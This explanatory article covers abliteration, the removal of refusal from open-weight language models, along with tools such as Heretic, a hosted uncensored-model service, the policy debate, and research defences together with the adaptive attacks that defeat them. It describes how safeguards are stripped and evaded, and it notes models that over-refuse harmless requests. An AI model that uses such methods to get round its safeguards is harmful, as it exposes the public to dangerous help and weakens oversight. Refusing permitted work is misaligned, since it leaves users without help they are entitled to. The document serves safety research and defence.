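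Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about abliterated models encouraging violence than about them supplying instructions. He described the models responding cheerfully to a user's plan to build a bomb, and said this could push an isolated person further towards violence. His concern comes from watching the models, and showing that abliteration makes them more encouraging would require a controlled comparison with the originals.

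A model that doesn't refuse can also be useful in legitimate work. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Hunter suggests that police could simulate possible terrorist attacks. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited models for offensive security, which often requires a model to write text that its safety training teaches it to refuse, such as a convincing phishing message for testing a company's defences.

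Weidmann's defence of Heretic is broader. He considers an AI model a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and therefore expects criminals to use it along with everybody else. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what a model may discuss. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, the existing distribution of power will become permanent. This argument would apply even if abliterated models caused some harm, so evidence of misuse alone can't settle his disagreement with his critics.

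### A company that sells access

In late summer 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration began offering a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers can use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it, so they don't need a powerful computer. The largest open models are too big for ordinary home hardware.

The company used orthogonalization to remove refusal and claims on its website that "everything else is left alone", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Edits of other models have sometimes reduced mathematical ability or changed decisions that involved no refusal, so customers would need comparisons with the original GLM-5.3 to check that claim.

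Abliteration presents the service as a way to help defenders. Security teams often practice red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says the company's co-founder, who gives his name as Devon, wants defenders to be able to imitate attackers and "move as fast as possible". There is evidently some demand for such a service. Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

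A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Customers can add their own restrictions through a moderation layer, and the company is working on measures against violence. But the service launched without robust identity checks. This seriously weakens the company's argument, which depends on defenders using the model, because the company can't reliably tell them from attackers.

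Critics expect abliterated models to cause harm. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared them to "sociopaths". The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market of companies selling versions of mainstream models that lack safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

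Some security firms find abliterated models valuable for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Fine-tuning can teach a model the particular skills a firm needs, whereas abliteration only makes it less likely to refuse tasks it can already do.

A few weeks before the launch, Hadley had warned that somebody might run a large model without safeguards as a hosted service in a country with permissive laws. The first prominent example was in California. Such a service makes a powerful model easier to reach, but its operator can record requests, block some of them and close accounts, and the authorities know whom to contact. Only the user has that control over a downloaded model.

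### Does abliteration make open release more dangerous?

Arditi and colleagues, who published the method, estimated that removing refusal from a model with 70 billion parameters would cost less than $5. They argued that the method did not substantially change the risk of publishing a model's weights, because people could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Hadley cites a 2023 study that supports this premise, in which Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model of the same size until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. The fine-tuning cost less than $200, and the extra expense would hardly matter to someone planning a serious crime.

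This argument is about the risk that a new method adds. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, the relevant comparison is between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the difference in dangerous capabilities between the two the model's "safety gap". Suppose a model completes 10% of a set of dangerous tasks with its safeguards, 58% after fine-tuning and 60% after abliteration. Abliteration adds only 2 percentage points to what an attacker could already achieve by fine-tuning, but publishing the weights exposes a safety gap of 50 points. Arditi and colleagues could therefore be right that their method adds little risk, even if releasing a particular model was unwise.

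Their comparison also assumes an attacker who can fine-tune a model, which requires training examples and some knowledge of how to use them. Heretic requires neither, so by this measure the method has added more risk than its low cost suggests. But people who can't fine-tune a model could instead download one that somebody else had fine-tuned. The added risk is greatest for new models, since an automated tool can produce an edited copy before anyone has published a fine-tuned one.

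The larger change since 2024 is in what the models can do. The Irish Times reports that open models have historically trailed the leading proprietary ones by six to 12 months, and NPR cites a similar estimate from the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. If the gap stays the same while both kinds of model improve, each new abliterated model can help with harder tasks than the last. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers warn that the possible consequences of removing safeguards grow as models become more powerful, but they also consider open models essential to research and accountability.

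Hadley gives a recent example of these capabilities. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the version of Kimi K3 that its developer, Moonshot AI, was offering online. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. Later that month, Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. But the original model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws), and abliteration adds little risk on a task that the original model already attempts.

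Hadley's own benchmark shows how often safeguards fail even in unedited models. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The same requests succeeded 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Two models whose safeguards had been removed by third parties complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing refusal therefore makes harmful help much more reliable, but the increase should be measured from the unmodified models' rates, not from zero. The benchmark probably understates those rates, because the testers asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal.

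Defenders of open release often reply that dangerous information is already on the internet. Hadley's team tested this by comparing the models' answers with the results of automated web searches for the same information. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Only two of the 27 were stripped models, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their safeguards. This weakens the defenders' argument, but it also shows that a malicious user can sometimes get more than a search would provide without an abliterated model.

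Other terrorism researchers are more sceptical about the threat. Hadley discusses a 2026 article by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they can do. They also point out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees, but thinks an abliterated model on a private computer fits this description almost perfectly. It also has no provider to monitor its user or withdraw access.

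This is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but it is a prediction. It also applies better to small models than to the most capable ones. Hadley acknowledges that an individual could not run a model as large as Kimi K3 at home, so the models terrorists can most easily use in private are weaker than the ones that cause the most concern, at least until small models catch up or more companies offer large ones as a service.

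The claim that abliteration hardly changed the risk was reasonable in 2024 for attackers with technical skills. It is less convincing for people without those skills, although nobody has measured how many of them now cause harm they otherwise could not. The growing capability of models is a stronger reason for concern, but it would make removing safeguards more dangerous even if fine-tuning were still the only way to do it.

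### How governments, developers and hosts have responded

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models organised by NCITE. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market". WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, another station's copy of the NPR report, adds the correction that Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, where people can get the models and tools, are not black markets. Lawmakers who want to restrict abliteration would have to deal with ordinary, legal websites that also host a lot of useful research.

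No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Gizmodo. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. Gizmodo reports that under the resulting framework, the largest US developers would submit models for a safety check, but open-source models are exempt. The check therefore leaves out the models that people can abliterate. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who commits a crime with a model's help.

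Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can also limit access to models that developers trained specifically for "harmful purposes", according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited by NPR. It is unclear whether such a rule would cover abliterated models, since their makers remove refusal without training them for any particular purpose. Hugging Face still lists thousands of abliterated models and has not excluded them as a group. Removing a listing would not delete copies that people have already downloaded, and Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites take abliterated models down.

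Some developers have become more cautious about publishing weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A delay can give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but it does not stop anyone from editing the model afterwards. Abliteration launched its version of GLM-5.3 the month after the weights came out.

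Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards before publishing the weights, and then report the results. If removal succeeds and the model is highly capable, the developer might restrict or cancel the release. He knows of no developer that has published such a test for a major open-weight release. He also wants companies that run models for customers to check who is using versions without safeguards. Hadley supports open-weight models in general, because they let organisations and countries run capable systems privately and under their own laws.

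A developer's test would be more informative if the removal succeeded than if it failed. The public version of Olmo-3.1-32B showed that another person's edit may remove refusals that a limited search leaves in place. Publishing the weights also gives other people unlimited time to try new methods, and the developer cannot recall the model if one works. Hadley would therefore prefer a technical solution that ties refusal so closely to a model's abilities that nobody can remove it without making the model much less useful.

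## Can refusal be made to survive removal of the direction?

Researchers have tried to protect refusal by training models to refuse while the direction is missing, by changing how models word their refusals, and by making the direction harder to find. These defences have mostly worked well against the form of abliteration their developers had in mind, but much of the protection often disappeared when researchers changed the attack or the model.

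Any of these defences must be in place before a developer first publishes a model. As Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, an attacker who has the unprotected weights can edit those instead. The defences can protect new releases, but not open models that people have already downloaded.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its activations during part of the training. The model can't rely on the direction during that part, so the training has to strengthen other signals that lead to refusal. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues developed the method in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) after finding that four kinds of jailbreak prompt also weaken the direction. Those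 jailbreaks largely failed when the researchers restored it, so the researchers expected the training to help against jailbreaks as well as abliteration.

Let $x$ be a harmful request with refusal $y$, and $x'$ a harmless request with helpful answer $y'$. The training minimises the average of

$$-\,p\,\log P(y \mid x,\ \text{direction removed}) \;-\; (1-p)\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \log P(y' \mid x')$$

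where $p$ is the probability of removing the direction. The first two terms teach the model to refuse with and without it, and the third keeps the model helpful on ordinary requests. The direction can move as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recalculated it every four training steps.

The table shows each model's attack success rate after the direction was removed. The middle column is a control model, trained on the same refusals but without removing the direction during training.

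| Model | Original | Refusal training only | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Removing the direction during training produced almost all the improvement in Llama-3, but in Gemma about two thirds of it came from ordinary refusal training. The models lost little in ordinary use. MMLU scores changed by less than a point, and scores on MT-Bench, which grades conversational replies out of 10, fell by at most 0.26. Mistral answered 88.4% of a set of harmless but risky-sounding prompts, down from 92.4%, while the other two models' rates hardly changed.

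*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, a training method that removes the direction at random places in the model. It selects each layer, and then each token within the selected layers, with a probability of 0.5, so it removes the direction in about a quarter of all places. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model must then switch to a refusal.

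Xie and colleagues report that the defence DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% across six kinds of attack, but four of these don't use the refusal direction. For attacks that removed the direction, the success rate fell from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3 8B and from 78.9% to zero in Gemma 7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% in Llama-2 7B. DeepRefusal also lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94 and its GSM8K score from 75.4% to 72.4%.

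In a separate comparison on Llama-3, removing the direction more often during training made the model more resistant to attack but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Attack success fell from 73.5% at a removal probability of 0.3 to 3.3% at 0.5 and zero at 0.7, while over-refusal rose from 23.5% to 28.5% and then 40.5%.

The two groups disagree about whether to recalculate the direction during training. When Xie and colleagues recalculated it, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 75.8% of the time, and the group found the new directions unstable. Yu and colleagues also recalculated it but reported a success rate of 10.4% on the same model. These results are not directly comparable because the attacks were not equally strong. Against the undefended Llama-3, they succeeded 53.3% of the time in one study and 92.5% in the other.

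Training a model under attack may also move refusal instead of spreading it out. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model shifted refusal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions. An attacker who searched every layer could find it again. This result comes from one model and may not hold for ReFAT or DeepRefusal, but it shows that a model can withstand the removal of its old direction while still storing refusal at least as compactly.

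### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Most chat models refuse in a sentence or two of stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this makes the refusal signal easy to isolate. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

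The table shows refusal rates and MMLU scores, in percent, before and after abliteration.

| Model | Refusal, original | Refusal, extended | MMLU, original | MMLU, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

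Abliteration reduced refusal by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models, but by at most 9.1 points in the models fine-tuned to give extended refusals. The fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Abliteration did more damage to two of the fine-tuned models than to their original versions, which could discourage an attacker who wants a capable model.

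Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over many dimensions. As evidence, they report that abliteration reduced the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 13% in the defended version. The conclusion also fits Labunets's finding that more varied refusal openings make removing one direction less effective.

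Another possible explanation is that the refusal signal is still compact but appears later, so the usual method misses it. The attack estimates the direction from activations on the prompt, and a model that gives extended refusals starts by describing the topic, much as it would for a harmless question.

Two features of the test may also exaggerate the benefit. First, the main results compare the defended models with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on short refusals to the same prompts, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training. Second, the judge model classified replies as safe or unsafe, and incoherent replies are usually safe. About 11% of the defended Llama-2's replies were incoherent after abliteration.

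### Making the direction hard to estimate

An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing activations, so a developer can try to spoil that comparison. Truong's method, called refusal aliases, changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write a small random vector $\mathbf{a}$ wherever they would have written along the refusal direction. In its simplest form, the edit is

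$$W' = W + (\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W$$

Abliteration subtracts the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, while this edit replaces it with $\mathbf{a}$. A second edit adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that later layers respond to the alias approximately as they would have to the original signal.

Truong measured the results with a refusal score, which is not a percentage; higher means more refusal. Abliteration lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 in the original Llama-3 8B and from 10.2 to 7.8 in the defended version, which therefore scored 2.16 points higher after abliteration. In Gemma 2 9B, the defence raised the score after abliteration from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the unedited model's 7.1. It also lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.2% to 33.6%, although Llama's fell by only 1.4 percentage points. *LLM Abliteration Prevention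 Via Refusal Aliases*, Truong's conference abstract, reports the same 2.16-point gain for Llama 3.1, so it is unclear which version of Llama the result describes.

The method may not hide the right direction. Truong describes it as centring the activations for harmful and harmless prompts before looking for the directions to replace. If it centres each group separately, it removes the difference between their averages, as the edit by Agnihotri and colleagues did.

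Instead of hiding the signal, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a much larger one for the attacker to find. They take over a few little-used neurons in the MLP blocks and make them respond to the refusal direction. Each neuron then writes a decoy along another direction $\mathbf{u}$, orthogonal to it. If $a$ is the projection of the neuron's input onto the refusal direction, the decoy is

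$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ set its strength, and $\sigma$ is a function that is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. The decoy is therefore weak on most harmless prompts and grows roughly with the square of $a$ on harmful ones.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3 along the refusal direction and the decoy adds a difference of 30 along $\mathbf{u}$. The attacker's estimate then has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the refusal direction, and ablating it removes only 1% of the refusal signal. But the decoy has to be well chosen. Attack success on Llama-3 8B was 85.1% with no defence, 72.3% with random decoy directions, and 1.8% with optimized ones.

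The optimization takes about two minutes on one GPU and leaves the rest of the model's weights unchanged. It kept attack success below 10% against standard direction removal in six model families. It lowered Llama-3's MMLU score from 68.1% to 66.8% and its MT-Bench score from 7.89 to 7.38. Against Heretic, the automated tool, it reduced attack success from 88.7% to 18%.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the attacker measures. They fine-tune a model to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction:

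$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average of each group's projections and $v$ is their variance. If the averages are 6.4 and 1.4 and both variances are 1, then $d$ is 12.5. Moving the averages to 4.4 and 3.4 lowers $d$ to 0.5. Other parts of the training require the model to keep refusing what it refused before and answering what it answered, so it has to distinguish the two groups in some other way.

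On a harm scale from 0 to 1, INSEP reduced Qwen2.5 7B's average score after direction removal from 0.80 to 0.05, and its score under Heretic from 0.85 to 0.17. MMLU scores and over-refusal hardly changed. The attacks mostly estimated the direction from prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data, which may have made them easier to resist. Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who optimize a direction on the defended model itself.

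### What happens when the test changes

Muhamed and colleagues compared their decoys with earlier defences on Llama-3 8B. Two of the earlier defences, circuit breakers and RepBend, fine-tune a model to change how it represents harmful content. The table gives attack success rates under standard direction removal, under Heretic, and in the worst case against an attacker who adapts to the defence. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered when not under attack.

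| Defence | Standard removal | Heretic | Adaptive attacker | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

All four defences appear to work very well against standard removal. ReFAT gave almost no protection against Heretic, while RepBend stopped nearly every Heretic attack. An adaptive attacker succeeded more than half the time against each of the four. The 65% figure comes from a version with more varied decoys, which protect better against stronger attacks but worse against the simplest one.

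Brugere and colleagues also found that ReFAT gave no protection against Heretic in Qwen2.5 7B, where the harm score was 0.85 with and without the defence. The table's figure for harmless prompts conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues, whose ReFAT version of Llama-3 answered 97.6% of them. The results for a defence can evidently differ quite a lot when another group trains or tests it.

How well a defense works depends on the model and on how the attacker estimates the direction. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of direction removal from 84.9% to zero in Yi-1.5 9B, but only from 66.5% to 65.0% in Gemma 2 9B. Xie and colleagues raised the success rate against circuit breakers in Llama-3 from 1.2% to 48.0% by changing how they estimated the direction.

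A low attack success rate can also mean that the defence has ruined the model. One kind of adversarial training reduced attack success on Yi-1.5 to zero, but the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined harm, reply quality, over-refusal and retained knowledge into a single score, and used it to compare INSEP with six other defences on eight models. Each of the six scored worse than no defence on at least one model, while INSEP had the highest average, 0.80 against 0.47 for the undefended models. The six were at a disadvantage because they ran at their published settings. Tuning improved some scores on Qwen2.5 7B by up to 0.32, but the best of the six still reached only 0.76 there, against 0.86 for INSEP.

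Defences against harmful fine-tuning have a similar weakness. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two of them, TAR and SEAM. Against SEAM in Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration still succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests, depending on the benchmark, compared with 85% to 97% without a defence. TAR did better, but abliteration still raised attack success from 5% to 26% on one benchmark and from 4% to 62% on another.

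These figures overstate the success of any single edited version of the model, because a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 versions answered it harmfully. With one version chosen in advance, the success rates against SEAM were 58%, 84% and 8% on the three benchmarks. Kuo and colleagues also proposed abliteration-resistant tuning, which simulates abliteration during training, but it lowered success rates by only 10% to 20%.

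They attribute the failures to the fact that the model still has the harmful knowledge it learned in pretraining, so blocking one way around its refusals leaves the others open.

Some edits don't use a refusal direction, so hiding or disguising that direction may not stop them. One example is the fitted edit in Young's comparison of older and newer models. It worked well even on the newer OLMo model, which had resisted direction-based edits. Young warns that defences built around estimating the direction may lose their value as such edits spread. Young also says nobody had published an evaluation of the fitted edit before that comparison, so there is little evidence about whether any of these defences would withstand it.

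Most tests of these defences also exclude fine-tuning, although anyone with a model's weights can try it. Muhamed and colleagues justify this by their focus on automated tools, the easiest way to remove refusal. If those tools failed, many people would be unable to edit a model themselves, but they could still download one that a more skilled person had edited by another method.

Young and Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, both cite research showing that it is easy to overstate how durable safeguards are. Young notes that small changes to an attack can reverse a result. Russinovich adds that researchers need to derive each attack from the defended model, because an attack prepared for the original may fail for reasons a real attacker could easily correct. A convincing test would therefore try several kinds of attack, adapt each to the defence, and check that the model still gives useful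 answers.

### Withholding the knowledge, or making it unreliable

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals won't enable it to explain how. Developers can aim to prevent that learning by filtering documents on selected subjects out of the pretraining data. This protection doesn't depend on a refusal direction or any other mechanism that an attacker could switch off.

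Filtering suits subjects such as biological weapons, where a harmful answer requires specialised knowledge that few documents contain. It can do much less to prevent scams, harassment or defamation, because a model can produce these with the same general writing ability it needs for harmless tasks. A model trained to refuse can decline those requests, and it can still answer legitimate questions on the same subject. A filtered model cannot provide the removed knowledge to anyone, including researchers with a good reason to ask.

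Russinovich points out that filtering also can't help models that are already trained, and that attackers can sometimes recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove from a finished model. Someone who has the missing information could also add it back by fine-tuning the model or including it in a prompt, so filtering protects best against people who depend on the model for that information.

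Filtering and rewriting the training text did not protect refusal in Agnihotri and colleagues' experiments on SmolLM2. But they counted refusals and did not measure whether the answers contained the dangerous knowledge that filtering is supposed to keep out.

Russinovich's own defence, Fool's Gold, assumes that attackers will remove refusal and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. It simulates abliteration during training and teaches the model, in that state, to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong to questions about chemical and biological hazards. Separate training objectives keep the unedited model refusing as before and answering ordinary questions correctly.

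A controlled experiment on Qwen3 14B shows that training can make a behaviour depend on abliteration. Russinovich trained the model to output a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When the training took place under simulated abliteration, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies before the model was actually abliterated and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of replies before and 0.14% afterwards.

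Russinovich then tested the full defence on eight models, seven of which met preset criteria for effectiveness and ordinary performance. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests contained an error that a judge model classified as making the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in abliterated models without the defence. A persistent attacker could still recover a fully usable procedure from Qwen3 14B for 8.3% of the test requests, and from some other models for considerably more.

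The defence is also much weaker against someone who can check the answers or get the correct details elsewhere. Wrong instructions can be dangerous too, since an error in a chemical procedure could cause an accident. Russinovich thinks that making the false answers reliably harmless is an unsolved problem, and that their content needs stronger checks before anyone deploys the method.

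## How compactly is refusal stored?

Some defences against abliteration try to spread refusal more widely through a model, on the assumption that refusal is easy to remove because it is stored compactly. "Compactly" can mean three things: the edit that removes refusal takes few numbers to describe, the edit changes few weights, or only a small part of the network produces refusals. The standard edit of Llama-3 70B takes 8,192 numbers to describe but changes about 25 billion weights, and neither figure measures how much of the network produces refusals.

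### The count for Llama-3 70B

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The inner layer of each MLP block has 28,672 neurons. Each attention block has 64 heads, and *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, lists 128 numbers per head. Together the heads output 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers, the same size as the residual stream, so the attention output matrix is square.

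The table counts the entries in the matrices that weight orthogonalization changes.

| Matrix | Size | Number of matrices | Entries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 128,000 × 8,192 | 1 | 1.05 billion |
| Attention output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 80 | 5.37 billion |
| MLP output | 8,192 × 28,672 | 80 | 18.79 billion |
| All edited matrices | | 161 | 25.21 billion |

The model has about 70.5 billion parameters, including those in matrices that the edit does not change. The edit changes nearly 36% of these parameters, while the refusal direction has only one number for every 8.6 million parameters in the model.

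Neither figure measures refusal itself very well. Any direction in this model, even a random one, takes 8,192 numbers to describe, because that is the length of the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues discovered that removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal. The description is also short only because the person making the edit already has the model. The amount subtracted from each matrix depends on the matrix's own entries as well as on the direction.

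The figure of 25 billion depends on the coordinates in which the model happens to be written. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices without changing what the model does. If the rotation made the refusal direction the first coordinate, the same edit would only have to set the first number of every output to zero. It would then change

$$80 \times (8{,}192 + 28{,}672) + 128{,}000 = 3{,}077{,}120$$

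weights, or about 0.004% of the model. The edited model would behave in the same way whether the edit changed 25 billion weights or 3 million.

The size of the change is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If a matrix wrote equally strongly in all 8,192 directions, removing one of them would reduce the sum of its squared entries by about 0.012%. The real reduction could be larger if the matrix writes more strongly along the refusal direction than along most others.

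The description can be much longer for models that resist direction-based edits. Young reports that the direction-based edits in the comparison of older and newer models had ranks from one to six, while the fitted edit had a rank of 50. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3 70B, a separate rank-50 change to each of the two output matrices in every layer would take about 213 million numbers to describe. Refusal may need fewer, and Young warns against treating a comparison between the edits as a test of the geometry of refusal.

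### Searching for refusal in the weights

A different approach is to look for the weights on which refusal depends. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. Their most successful method gives each weight a score:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\right|$$

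Here $L(x)$ measures how poorly the model predicts the reply in example $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over examples. The score estimates how much the prediction would change if the weight were set to zero.

The researchers scored each weight twice, once using refusals of harmful requests and once using helpful replies to ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary replies. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original model. The researchers used keyword matching to identify successful attacks, so some of the replies they counted may not have been useful.

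They also looked for safety-critical ranks, the separate output directions of each matrix that matter most for refusal. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) greatly weakened refusal. In one example, after they removed the parts of the top six safety ranks that did not overlap with the top 96 ranks for ordinary tasks, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests in normal use, while its accuracy was still 0.58.

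Even 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, whereas the refusal direction in the same model has 4,096 numbers.

A low rank also doesn't guarantee a harmless edit. When Wei and colleagues removed only the most important safety rank, without protecting ordinary abilities, accuracy fell to 0.38. Abliteration also makes a rank-one change to each matrix but usually does much less damage, probably because it chooses what to remove differently. The top safety rank is the direction in which a matrix writes most strongly while the model is refusing, and this may include much of what the model needs to produce any sentence. Abliteration uses the difference in means, which cancels out whatever harmful and harmless prompts have in common.

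### Whether the safety-critical weights are always the same

If refusal occupied a fixed set of weights, researchers should find roughly the same set whichever harmful prompts they used. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten collections of harmful prompts. They ran four published methods for finding safety regions, including the one by Wei and colleagues, and measured the overlap between the resulting regions:

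$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

The overlap between the regions is the number of weights found with all ten collections divided by the number found with at least one, so it would be 1 if the regions were identical. With the scoring method above, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across four models. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after the researchers removed weights that were also important for ordinary instructions. They could not identify any consistent regions with a method that looks for whole safety layers.

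Li and colleagues conclude that the existing methods don't find a stable safety region. That seems right, but an overlap of 0.2 among ten regions is larger than it sounds. If the regions are equally large, all ten must share between 22% and 71% of each region's weights. Random selections of 3% of the weights would have practically no overlap. The methods do find something real, but the weights they select also depend on the prompts. When each prompt collection covered only one kind of harm, collections with more similar content generally produced more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77 for the two methods that score individual weights.

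Wei and colleagues tried to preserve safety in the 7-billion-parameter model by freezing safety-critical weights, so that fine-tuning could not change them. This gave little protection when they fine-tuned the model on 100 examples of ordinary instructions. The attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with 67% of the weights frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, reducing the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. According to Li and colleagues, two other groups did preserve safety by freezing the regions they had identified, so the result may depend on the method.

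The evidence therefore supports the estimate that removing 3% of Llama 2's weights disables refusal, but it is much weaker evidence that refusal is located in those particular weights.

### What safety training adds

Refusal might also be compact in the sense that training adds little to what the model could already do. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this mainly in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, such as "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part was unsafe by itself, so the model had to learn which combinations to refuse. The researchers then compared the weights before and after safety training:

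$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

In the MLP blocks examined, the weight change $\Delta W$ was small and mostly affected unsafe inputs. It separated them from safe inputs by moving their activations in directions that the original matrix had hardly used. As training progressed, the activations for unsafe inputs also came to vary mainly along one direction, which accounted for about 62% of their variance, compared with 12% for the strongest direction among safe inputs.

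The researchers also multiplied $\Delta W$ by a number larger than 1 before adding it to the original weights. For one training method, this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs. The successful jailbreaks in the study produced activations similar to those for safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ hardly affected them.

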